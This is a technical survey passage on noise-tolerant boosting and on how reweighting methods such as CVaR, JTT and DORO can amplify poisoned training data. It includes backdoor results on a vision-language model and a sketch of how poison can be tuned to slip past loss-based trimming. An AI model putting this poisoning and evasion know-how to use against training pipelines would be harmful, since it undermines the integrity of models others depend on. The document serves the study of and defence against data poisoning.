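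To get a more useful hypothesis, the booster has to supply data in which about half of the examples are truly positive. Keeping only the examples labelled +1 does not achieve this. The true positives among them are 0.08 × 0.9 = 7.2 percent of all the data, while negatives with flipped labels are 0.92 × 0.1 = 9.2 percent. Only 44 percent of the selected examples are truly positive, so the constant −1 is still right 56 percent of the time. A weak learner with a guaranteed advantage of 0.05 can keep returning it.

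The booster could also repeat two examples many times, in case exactly one is positive. Kalai and Servedio therefore give their weak learner a lookup table, which returns the majority label for inputs that occur often in the weak learner's data and −1 for all others. The booster could have built this table itself. The weak learner reveals the target only when nearly half of its data consists of true positives outside the table, and the booster has almost no chance of assembling such data.

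The booster must also be unable to learn the target on its own, so Kalai and Servedio choose the target from a *pseudorandom* family, whose functions no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. The weak learner has the target built in, but a black-box booster cannot inspect its code. Pseudorandom families exist if one-way functions do, and under that assumption no efficient black-box booster can guarantee an error of η − τ for any fixed τ above zero.

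The limit depends on computing time. With exponential time, a booster could try every possible set of false labels in its sample and run an ordinary booster on each corrected version.

The achievable error also depends on what the weak learner guarantees. Kalai and Servedio define an *okay learner*, which must produce a hypothesis that beats chance on balanced data even when the noisy data it receives are unbalanced, so a constant prediction does not qualify. With an okay learner that tolerates random noise, their booster can reach any error above zero. The ordinary definition is more permissive and can accept a hypothesis that is negatively correlated with the target. For example, if the target is positive only when three random bits are all 1, a hypothesis that is positive only when all three are 0 agrees with it 75 percent of the time.

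#### Noise that depends on the input

Routing by predictions keeps a node's noise rate under control only if the noise is spread evenly over the inputs. If false labels are more common in one region, a node that collects examples there can have a noise rate much higher than η. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the existing branching-program boosters therefore do not work under Massart noise. Kalai and Servedio's filter relies on agreement with the noisy labels being proportional to agreement with the target, which is true only for uniform noise. A 2008 branching-program booster by Adam Kalai, Yishay Mansour and Elad Verbin handles agnostic noise, but it can turn Massart noise into a kind its weak learner cannot handle. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect one could adapt the technique, though they consider smooth boosting simpler and more efficient.

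### The adaptive version

The original booster makes poor use of a few good hypotheses. If layer t has a two-sided advantage of γ_t, its error bound is exp(−(Σγ_t)²/(2T)), which depends on the average advantage. Suppose one layer in ten has an advantage of 0.2 and the rest have only 0.01. The average is 0.029, so the bound reaches 1 percent after about 11,000 layers. *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) reduces this to about 2,250 by moving examples farther in the better layers.

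Each node now has a location on a line, and every example starts at 0. Long and Servedio redefine γ_t as the average of label times prediction, taken at the worst node in the layer and for the worse of the two classes. For predictions of +1 or −1, this is twice the advantage. An example at location β should move to

β + γ_t · h(x),

where h(x) can be any number between −1 and 1, so confident predictions also produce longer steps. The final classifier returns the sign of the example's last location.

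Applied exactly, this rule could create a new node for almost every example. The booster therefore places nodes in the next layer only at multiples of γ_t/2 and randomly rounds each example's location to a neighboring node. If γ_t = 0.2, the nodes are 0.1 apart. An example that should move to 0.43 goes to 0.4 with probability 0.7 and to 0.5 with probability 0.3, so its expected location is still 0.43.

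A positive example drifts to the right by at least γ_t² per layer, because a step has length γ_t and the average prediction is at least γ_t. Including the rounding, no step is longer than 1.5γ_t. For γ_t up to ½, the difference between a step and the guaranteed drift is then at most 2γ_t, and Azuma's inequality gives an error of at most

exp(−Σγ_t²/8).

AdaBoost's bound also depends on the sum of the squares, with a better constant. If all the hypotheses have the same advantage, the new bound equals the original one. The booster is less adaptive than AdaBoost in one respect, because a single poor node shortens the steps of its whole layer.

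The adaptive version also saves hypotheses by freezing nodes far from the origin. In layer t, it freezes every node whose distance from 0 exceeds

√(8 · Σ_{s<t} γ_s² · (2 ln t + ln(4/ε))),

and classifies the examples there by the sign of their location. The probability of freezing an example on the wrong side is at most ε/(4t²) in layer t, which adds up to less than ε/2 over all layers. With constant γ, there are about 1/γ² layers, and the nodes still in use number about 1/γ per layer instead of 1/γ². The total falls from about 1/γ⁴ to about 1/γ³, ignoring logarithms.

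Paths still do not depend on labels, so the adaptive version tolerates random label noise in the same way.

### Forged inputs: a derivation

Neither of Long and Servedio's papers analyses malicious noise. The following calculation is a derivation from their construction and not a published theorem.

An adversary who can forge inputs can influence where they go. Copies of one input follow the same path, apart from the coin flips that balance the hypotheses, so many forged examples may gather at one node. If a share η of the sample is forged and a node receives a share p of the sample, the forged share at that node can be as large as

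η/p.

This has the same form as the limit of η/κ for capped weights. But a smooth booster keeps κ close to the target error, whereas here p can be as low as the freezing threshold. For γ = τ = 0.1, the noise-tolerant booster has 2,721 layers, and the threshold is

2 × 0.1 / (3 × 2,721 × 2,722) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹.

If the weak learner tolerates 10 percent forged examples, this bound covers every node only when η is below 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one forged example in a billion. A sample of any realistic size would have to contain no forged examples, so the bound is useless.

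It does overstate the danger, because few clean examples reach a node that the adversary can overwhelm with so few forged ones. Adding up the damage over a whole layer gives a better bound. Each forged example can be at only one node per layer, so if the weak learner fails only at nodes where the forged share exceeds η₀, those nodes hold at most η/η₀ of the sample in any layer.

Now compare the real walk with an ideal one in which every hypothesis keeps its two-sided advantage. In each layer, the failing nodes can send at most a share η/η₀ of the sample to the wrong place. After T layers, the share of the sample that is clean but misclassified is at most

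exp(−γ²T/2) + Tη/η₀.

For γ = η₀ = 0.1 and a total error of 10 percent, one can allow 5 percent for each term. This takes about 600 layers and permits a noise rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, or one forged example in 120,000. For the same error and η₀, smooth boosting tolerates a noise rate close to 1 percent, about 1,200 times as high.

The assumption about the weak learner is also generous. An ordinary weak learner needs balanced data, and when one class is rare at a node, balancing can multiply the weight of forged examples in that class. The factor of T, however, assumes that forged examples do new damage in every layer, and a real attack might do much less.

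### A published guarantee for decision trees

There seems to be no published guarantee for martingale boosting under malicious noise. The closest such guarantee is for ordinary decision trees, which also route examples by predictions but never merge their branches. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, prove that algorithms such as ID3, C4.5 and CART tolerate nasty noise at rates up to the order of εγ. They add that the earlier branching-program boosters, including martingale boosting, have guarantees only for corrupted labels.

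These algorithms repeatedly choose the split that most reduces the *impurity* of the leaves, a measure of how mixed the labels are. The proof averages the corruption over the leaves instead of bounding it at each one. If a share η_ℓ of the examples at a leaf is forged, the covariance between a splitting function and the labels there changes by at most 2η_ℓ. The adversary cannot make η_ℓ large at every leaf, so some leaf still has a useful split as long as the tree's error is high enough. The algorithm needs only one such leaf at a time, which avoids the factor of T in the derivation above.

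If every leaf has a splitting function with an advantage of 0.1 on balanced data, the proof gives a final error of at most about 61η + ε. A noise rate of 0.08 percent and ε = 5 percent therefore keep the error just below 10 percent. But the size of the tree can grow as exp(1/(γ²ε²)), up to a constant in the exponent, and in this example the proof allows about 10¹⁰⁸⁶ leaves. Servedio's halfspace learner tolerates malicious noise at a rate of the same form, with the relative margin in place of γ, but outputs a single halfspace.

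Blanc and colleagues also show that the tolerated rate is nearly the best possible for these tree algorithms. Their target function depends on a few relevant features and has the same small correlation with each. The adversary inserts just enough examples in which all the relevant features predict the wrong label to cancel these correlations. No first split then reduces the impurity. The algorithm may keep splitting on irrelevant features, and the tree may need to grow exponentially large in the number of features before its error falls below ε.

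## What the results imply for reweighted training on poisoned data

A neural network can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group of inputs. Several training methods try to correct this by giving extra weight to examples with a high loss, much as boosters do with difficult examples. Members of the neglected group have a high loss, but so do mislabelled examples. The η/κ limit from smooth boosting on the total weight on corrupted examples applies directly to these methods, and so limits how far they can amplify *poison*, the usual name for corrupted examples in work on neural networks.

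### CVaR as a maximum over smooth distributions

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is a model's mean loss on the fraction α of examples where its loss is highest. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write it as a maximum over weightings D of the m training examples:

CVaR = max Σⱼ D(j) · ℓⱼ, subject to D(j) ≤ 1/(αm) for every j,

where ℓⱼ is the loss on example j. The constraint is the definition of an α-smooth distribution, so κ = α.

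The two descriptions agree because the weighting that maximises the sum puts 1/(αm) on each of the αm worst examples and nothing on the others. If an example has less than the maximum weight of 1/(αm) and another with a lower loss has some weight, moving weight from the second to the first raises the sum. Suppose that one of ten examples has a loss of 3, another has a loss of 2, and the other eight have losses of 0.25. The mean loss is 0.7, but at α = 0.2 the two worst examples each get half of the weight, so the CVaR is 2.5.

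CVaR training minimizes this maximum over models. Smooth boosting solves a closely related problem. If a weak learner has advantage γ on every κ-smooth distribution, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some vote over its hypotheses has a mean margin of at least 2γ on the worst fraction κ of the sample. The main difference is that SmoothBoost lowers an example's weight gradually, based on all past predictions for it, whereas CVaR uses only the current loss and gives each example either full weight or none.

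If 1 percent of the examples are poisoned and have the highest losses, they hold 0.01/0.1 = 10 percent of the weight at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 they hold all of it, so the model learns nothing from the clean data in that step.

The CVaR at level α is an upper bound on the mean loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the data, so protecting a small group requires a small α. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers of hair colour, blond men make up 0.85 percent of the training data. If α is set to that share, poison that makes up 1 percent of the data can receive all the weight.

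The argument behind the Kearns–Li limit shows that no other choice of weights can fully solve this problem. At a malicious noise rate of 1 percent, an adversary can match every true member of a group with a false one if the group makes up less than about 1 percent of the clean data.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, chooses the difficult examples only once:

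1. Train a first model for a limited number of passes over the data (epochs) and list the training examples it misclassifies. This list is the *error set*.
2. Train a second model on data in which every example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.

JTT works well on clean benchmarks. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, most waterbirds appear on water. Ordinary training reached 72.6 percent accuracy on the worst group, CVaR training 75.9 percent and JTT 86.7 percent. On CelebA the three figures were 47.2, 64.4 and 81.1 percent. JTT's average accuracy was 4 points lower than ordinary training's on Waterbirds and almost 8 points lower on CelebA.

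Suppose the error set is a share e of the data and includes all the poison. The poison's share of the reweighted data is then

λη / (1 + (λ − 1)e).

With λ = 20, e = 5 percent and η = 1 percent, this is 0.2/1.95, or about 10 percent. The result is the same as η/κ, because JTT's weighting is κ-smooth with

κ = e + (1 − e)/λ,

which is 0.0975 here. Since κ is always above e, the poison's share stays below η/e, or 20 percent, however large λ is. A first model that makes few mistakes is therefore a risk. If it misclassifies only the poison, λ = 20 gives the poison 17 percent of the weight and λ = 100 gives it 50 percent.

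The table applies this arithmetic to the settings that Liu and colleagues chose by tuning. The error set's approximate size is inferred from their figures for how much of the worst group it contains. The calculation assumes that 1 percent of the data is poison, that all the poison is in the error set or among the examples with the highest losses, and that the error set's size and the settings stay the same.

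| Dataset | Error set | λ | κ for JTT | Poison's share, JTT | α for CVaR | Poison's share, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.5% | 100 | 0.064 | 16% | 0.2 | 5% |
| CelebA | 9% | 50 | 0.11 | 9% | 0.00852 | 100% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 31% | 6 | 0.42 | 2.4% | 0.5 | 2% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 11% | 6 | 0.26 | 3.8% | 0.5 | 2% |

The two text datasets have little room for amplification, because their error sets are large and their factors small.

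JTT also keeps its error set fixed, which Liu and colleagues found important for accuracy. On Waterbirds, updating the set every 10 epochs instead of every 50 reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.6 to 77.1 percent. The disadvantage of a fixed set on poisoned data is that a false label stays upweighted by a factor of λ even after the second model has learned it. Under CVaR, a false label loses its weight once its loss is no longer among the highest.

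### Experiments on upweighted poison

The calculation above assumes that the error set contains all the poison. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested this assumption for JTT and for GEORGE, a method that clusters the examples and treats the smallest cluster as the neglected group. Both methods found most members of the real minority groups, but they often flagged an even higher share of the poison, between 98.2 and 100 percent.

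On Waterbirds, the worst group makes up 1.2 percent of the training data, and JTT's error set contains 87.5 percent of that group, or about 1 percent of the data. If 1 percent of the training data were poisoned and the error set contained all of it, the poison would get about as much extra weight as the group that JTT is supposed to help.

Giving poisoned items extra weight in training can decide whether an attack works. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) varied this weight while training LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which takes images and text as input, on the captioned photographs in Flickr8k.

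| Weight of each poisoned item | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The attack failed completely at the ordinary weight and succeeded every time at the highest one. For another model, BLIP-2, a factor of 10 was enough. Captions for clean images were slightly better at factors of 100 and 1,000 than at 1, so a check on clean images would not have revealed the attack. At a factor of 10, however, all four measures of caption quality fell sharply, one of them from 93.5 to 62.7. This dip, which the paper does not explain, suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

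The attacker set these weights directly, which is easier than getting a method such as JTT to raise them. The experiment therefore shows what amplification can do, but not how often upweighting hard examples would cause it.

### DORO: discarding the worst examples first

An obvious remedy is to remove the most suspicious examples before concentrating on the difficult ones. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) first checked whether outliers caused CVaR's poor results on real data. They used 5,049 training examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original data, CVaR training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy jumped up and down between epochs.

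Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. CVaR training became accurate and stable. This result alone is weak evidence, because the procedure also removes difficult clean examples. But when they flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while CVaR training became unstable again and much less accurate.

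DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) adds one step to CVaR. In each batch, it sorts the examples by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest loss, and computes the CVaR of the rest. With a batch of 1,000, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it discards 10 examples and trains on the next 99.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
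| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on plain CVaR on all three datasets, although the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments. The figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used different groups. DORO also reduced the fluctuation between epochs. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

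Choosing ε is a compromise because the discarded examples may belong to the group that needs help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased to 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5 percent of the dataset consists of outliers. The best α was about 0.25 for DORO, and for every method they tried it was well above the smallest group's share of 0.8 percent. One possible explanation is that, without trimming, outliers making up 0.5 percent of the data could hold 62 percent of the weight at α = 0.008 but only 2 percent at α = 0.25. But the best α depends on the setup, since Liu and colleagues' search on CelebA selected the smallest value they tried.

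These outliers were natural or random, but an adversary can avoid the trimming by making its examples slightly less extreme. Suppose the batch of 1,000 contains 10 poisoned examples whose losses rank just below those of 10 difficult clean ones. DORO discards those 10 clean examples and trains on 99 others, including all 10 poisoned examples, which get 10.1 percent of the weight. Plain CVaR would have given them at most 10 percent.

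DORO does come with a theorem, but it concerns the model with the lowest possible DORO loss, which the algorithm may not find. For CVaR, that model's loss on clean data exceeds the best achievable by at most

4σ√ε / α,

where σ is the model's root-mean-square loss on clean data. (Stronger assumptions about the losses improve the dependence on ε.) For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the bound is 4σ. This is no help, because a CVaR can never exceed σ/√α, which is about 3.2σ. The bound says something new only when α is more than 16 times ε.

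*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a trimming step like DORO's to another robust method and proves that the procedure converges as the sample grows. The proof assumes that discarding examples eventually removes the outliers' effect, which is difficult to ensure when an adversary chooses the outliers.

### Why trimming by loss can fail

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, give an example in which DORO's trimming removes the wrong points. The task is to estimate a mean, and the loss is each point's squared distance from the estimate. With α = 1, DORO minimises the mean loss after discarding the fraction ε of points with the highest loss.

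The clean points come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, so their true mean is zero and nearly all of them are about √d away from it. The adversary puts a fraction ε of the data at a single point, also at distance √d. No poisoned point looks unusual by itself, but together they shift the average by ε√d.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the initial estimate is 1 unit away from the true mean, in the direction of the poison. Relative to this estimate, the poison has a loss of about 9,800 and the clean points average about 10,000, so trimming discards only clean points. The next estimate then moves slightly closer to the poison. The error stays at 1 or more and would grow with the dimension, whereas a good robust estimator has an error on the order of √ε = 0.1 in any number of dimensions.

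Such an estimator uses the variance of the data in different directions instead of individual losses. The poisoned points all lie on one side, so they create extra variance in that direction. Klivans, Long and Servedio used this extra variance to find and remove coordinated outliers before averaging.

### A guarantee for linear models

Li and colleagues combine a robust estimator of this kind with protection against changes in the data distribution between training and use. A nasty adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the training sample. The distribution can also change in any way that moves the inputs by an average distance of at most r and leaves the labels alone, which keeps it within a *Wasserstein-1 ball* of radius r.

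For linear models, this second problem has a simple form. Suppose the loss is convex in the model's score w·x and its slope never exceeds ζ, as with the logistic loss, where ζ = 1. For the logistic loss and several others, the worst mean loss after the change equals

(mean loss on the original distribution) + rζ‖w‖.

Protection against shifted inputs therefore amounts to a penalty on large weights. What remains is to minimise the sum when some training examples are false. Every training example has a coefficient that approximates the slope of its loss, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

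1. Multiply each input by its coefficient. On clean data, the average of these products would show how to change w.
2. Estimate this average robustly. Find the direction in which the products vary most, reduce the influence of the most extreme ones, and repeat.
3. Use the estimate and the penalty to update w.
4. Update each example's coefficient from its score under the new w.

Step 4 uses the corrupted data without protection. This is safe because a false example can distort only its own coefficient, and the limit on the slope bounds every coefficient. Step 2 therefore always receives data in which only a small fraction of the products are wrong.

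If the clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and the sample is large enough (on the order of (d log d)/ε examples for d features), the final loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

σζ√ε · ‖w\*‖,

where w\* is the best weight vector. The bound requires nothing of the labels and, unlike the error of trimming in the example above, does not grow with d. Reducing the poison to a quarter halves it. But it is informative only for moderate weights. With the hinge loss, σ = ζ = 1 and ε = 1 percent, the expression reaches 1 when ‖w\*‖ is 10, and a model with all weights at zero already has a loss of 1.

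This guarantee does not make CVaR or JTT safe. The algorithm protects against moved inputs but never raises the weight of a neglected group. Li and colleagues deliberately avoid CVaR because it concentrates on extreme examples, and they describe it as the opposite of robust estimation. They leave nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, to future work.

### Poison with a low loss

The poisoned examples discussed so far have a high loss, but many backdoor attacks produce examples with a low loss. The trigger is simple and always comes with the same label, so a network can learn it before it learns the real task. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) measured the training loss under nine attacks. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on backdoor examples than on clean examples in the first few epochs, and the loss on backdoor examples fell faster under stronger attacks.

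A method that upweights difficult examples does not amplify poison that the model has learned. CVaR gives a poisoned example no weight while its loss is outside the worst fraction α. Under JTT, poison that the first model has learned is not in the error set, so it is not upweighted. If JTT upweights errors by λ = 20 and clean errors make up 5 percent of the data, the poison's share of the weight falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

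Discarding high-loss examples doesn't remove it either, since DORO would keep every poisoned example and discard clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* instead proposes widening the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples early in training, treating the examples with the lowest loss as suspicious, and making the model unlearn them. However, some backdoor examples keep a high loss even when the average is low, and after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too.

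These measurements seem to contradict *Like Oil and Water*, in which JTT's first model misclassified nearly all the poison. *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests how both can be true. It found that networks learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones in most cases, and that they learned the poison faster as its share or the strength of the trigger increased. In some cases with BadNets, an early backdoor attack, the network learned the poison more slowly than the clean data, yet the attack eventually succeeded.

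A small amount of poison with a faint trigger may thus still have a high loss when JTT compiles its error set. JTT may then upweight this poison, which is also the kind most likely to fail at its ordinary weight. This is a conjecture, because the evidence comes from separate experiments with different attacks and models.

### Which part of the boosting guarantee carries over

The poisoned examples' share of the total weight is at most η/κ for any model and any adversary, because the bound follows from arithmetic alone. Anyone training a network can record the largest weight at each step, use it to compute κ, and cap the weights if η/κ is too high.

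Even so, limiting an example's weight does not fully limit its influence. An example changes a network in proportion to its weight times its gradient, and a mislabelled example often has a much larger gradient than one the network has learned. If training also clips every gradient to a length of at most G, the poisoned examples contribute at most Gη/κ to the average update.

Smooth boosting also needs a weak learner with a proven tolerance η₀ for corrupted weight. Neural networks have no such proven η₀, so a cap that keeps the poison at 5 percent of the weight does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

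A large network can also fit every training example, including the false ones. If some setting of its parameters brings every loss to zero, that setting minimises the weighted total for *any* positive weights. Changing the weights affects how quickly the network learns each example, but it does not rule out a perfect fit to the poisoned examples. SmoothBoost can stop while it still misclassifies up to a fraction κ of the sample, so it never has to fit every false label.

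Reweighted networks need something similar. Liu and colleagues note that methods like theirs work only with early stopping or strong regularisation, which keep the network from fitting all the training data. After tuning on Waterbirds, they used a penalty on large parameters 10,000 times as strong for JTT as for ordinary training. These limits may also keep a network from memorising poisoned data, but nobody has proved how much poison they can withstand.

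A proven η₀ would also not cover backdoors, because the noise models measure error only on the clean distribution. If the trigger almost never appears in clean inputs, a network can produce the attacker's chosen output every time it does appear and still have a low error.

A tester can estimate a network's tolerance for poison by experiment. Suppose the network stays accurate when the tester adds 5 percent poison of several known kinds, and the real data contain at most 0.5 percent. Then CVaR with α of at least 0.1 keeps the poison's share of the training weight within the tested range. The tester should repeat the experiment on reweighted data, because a network that withstands 5 percent poison among ordinary examples may fail when the other 95 percent are all difficult.
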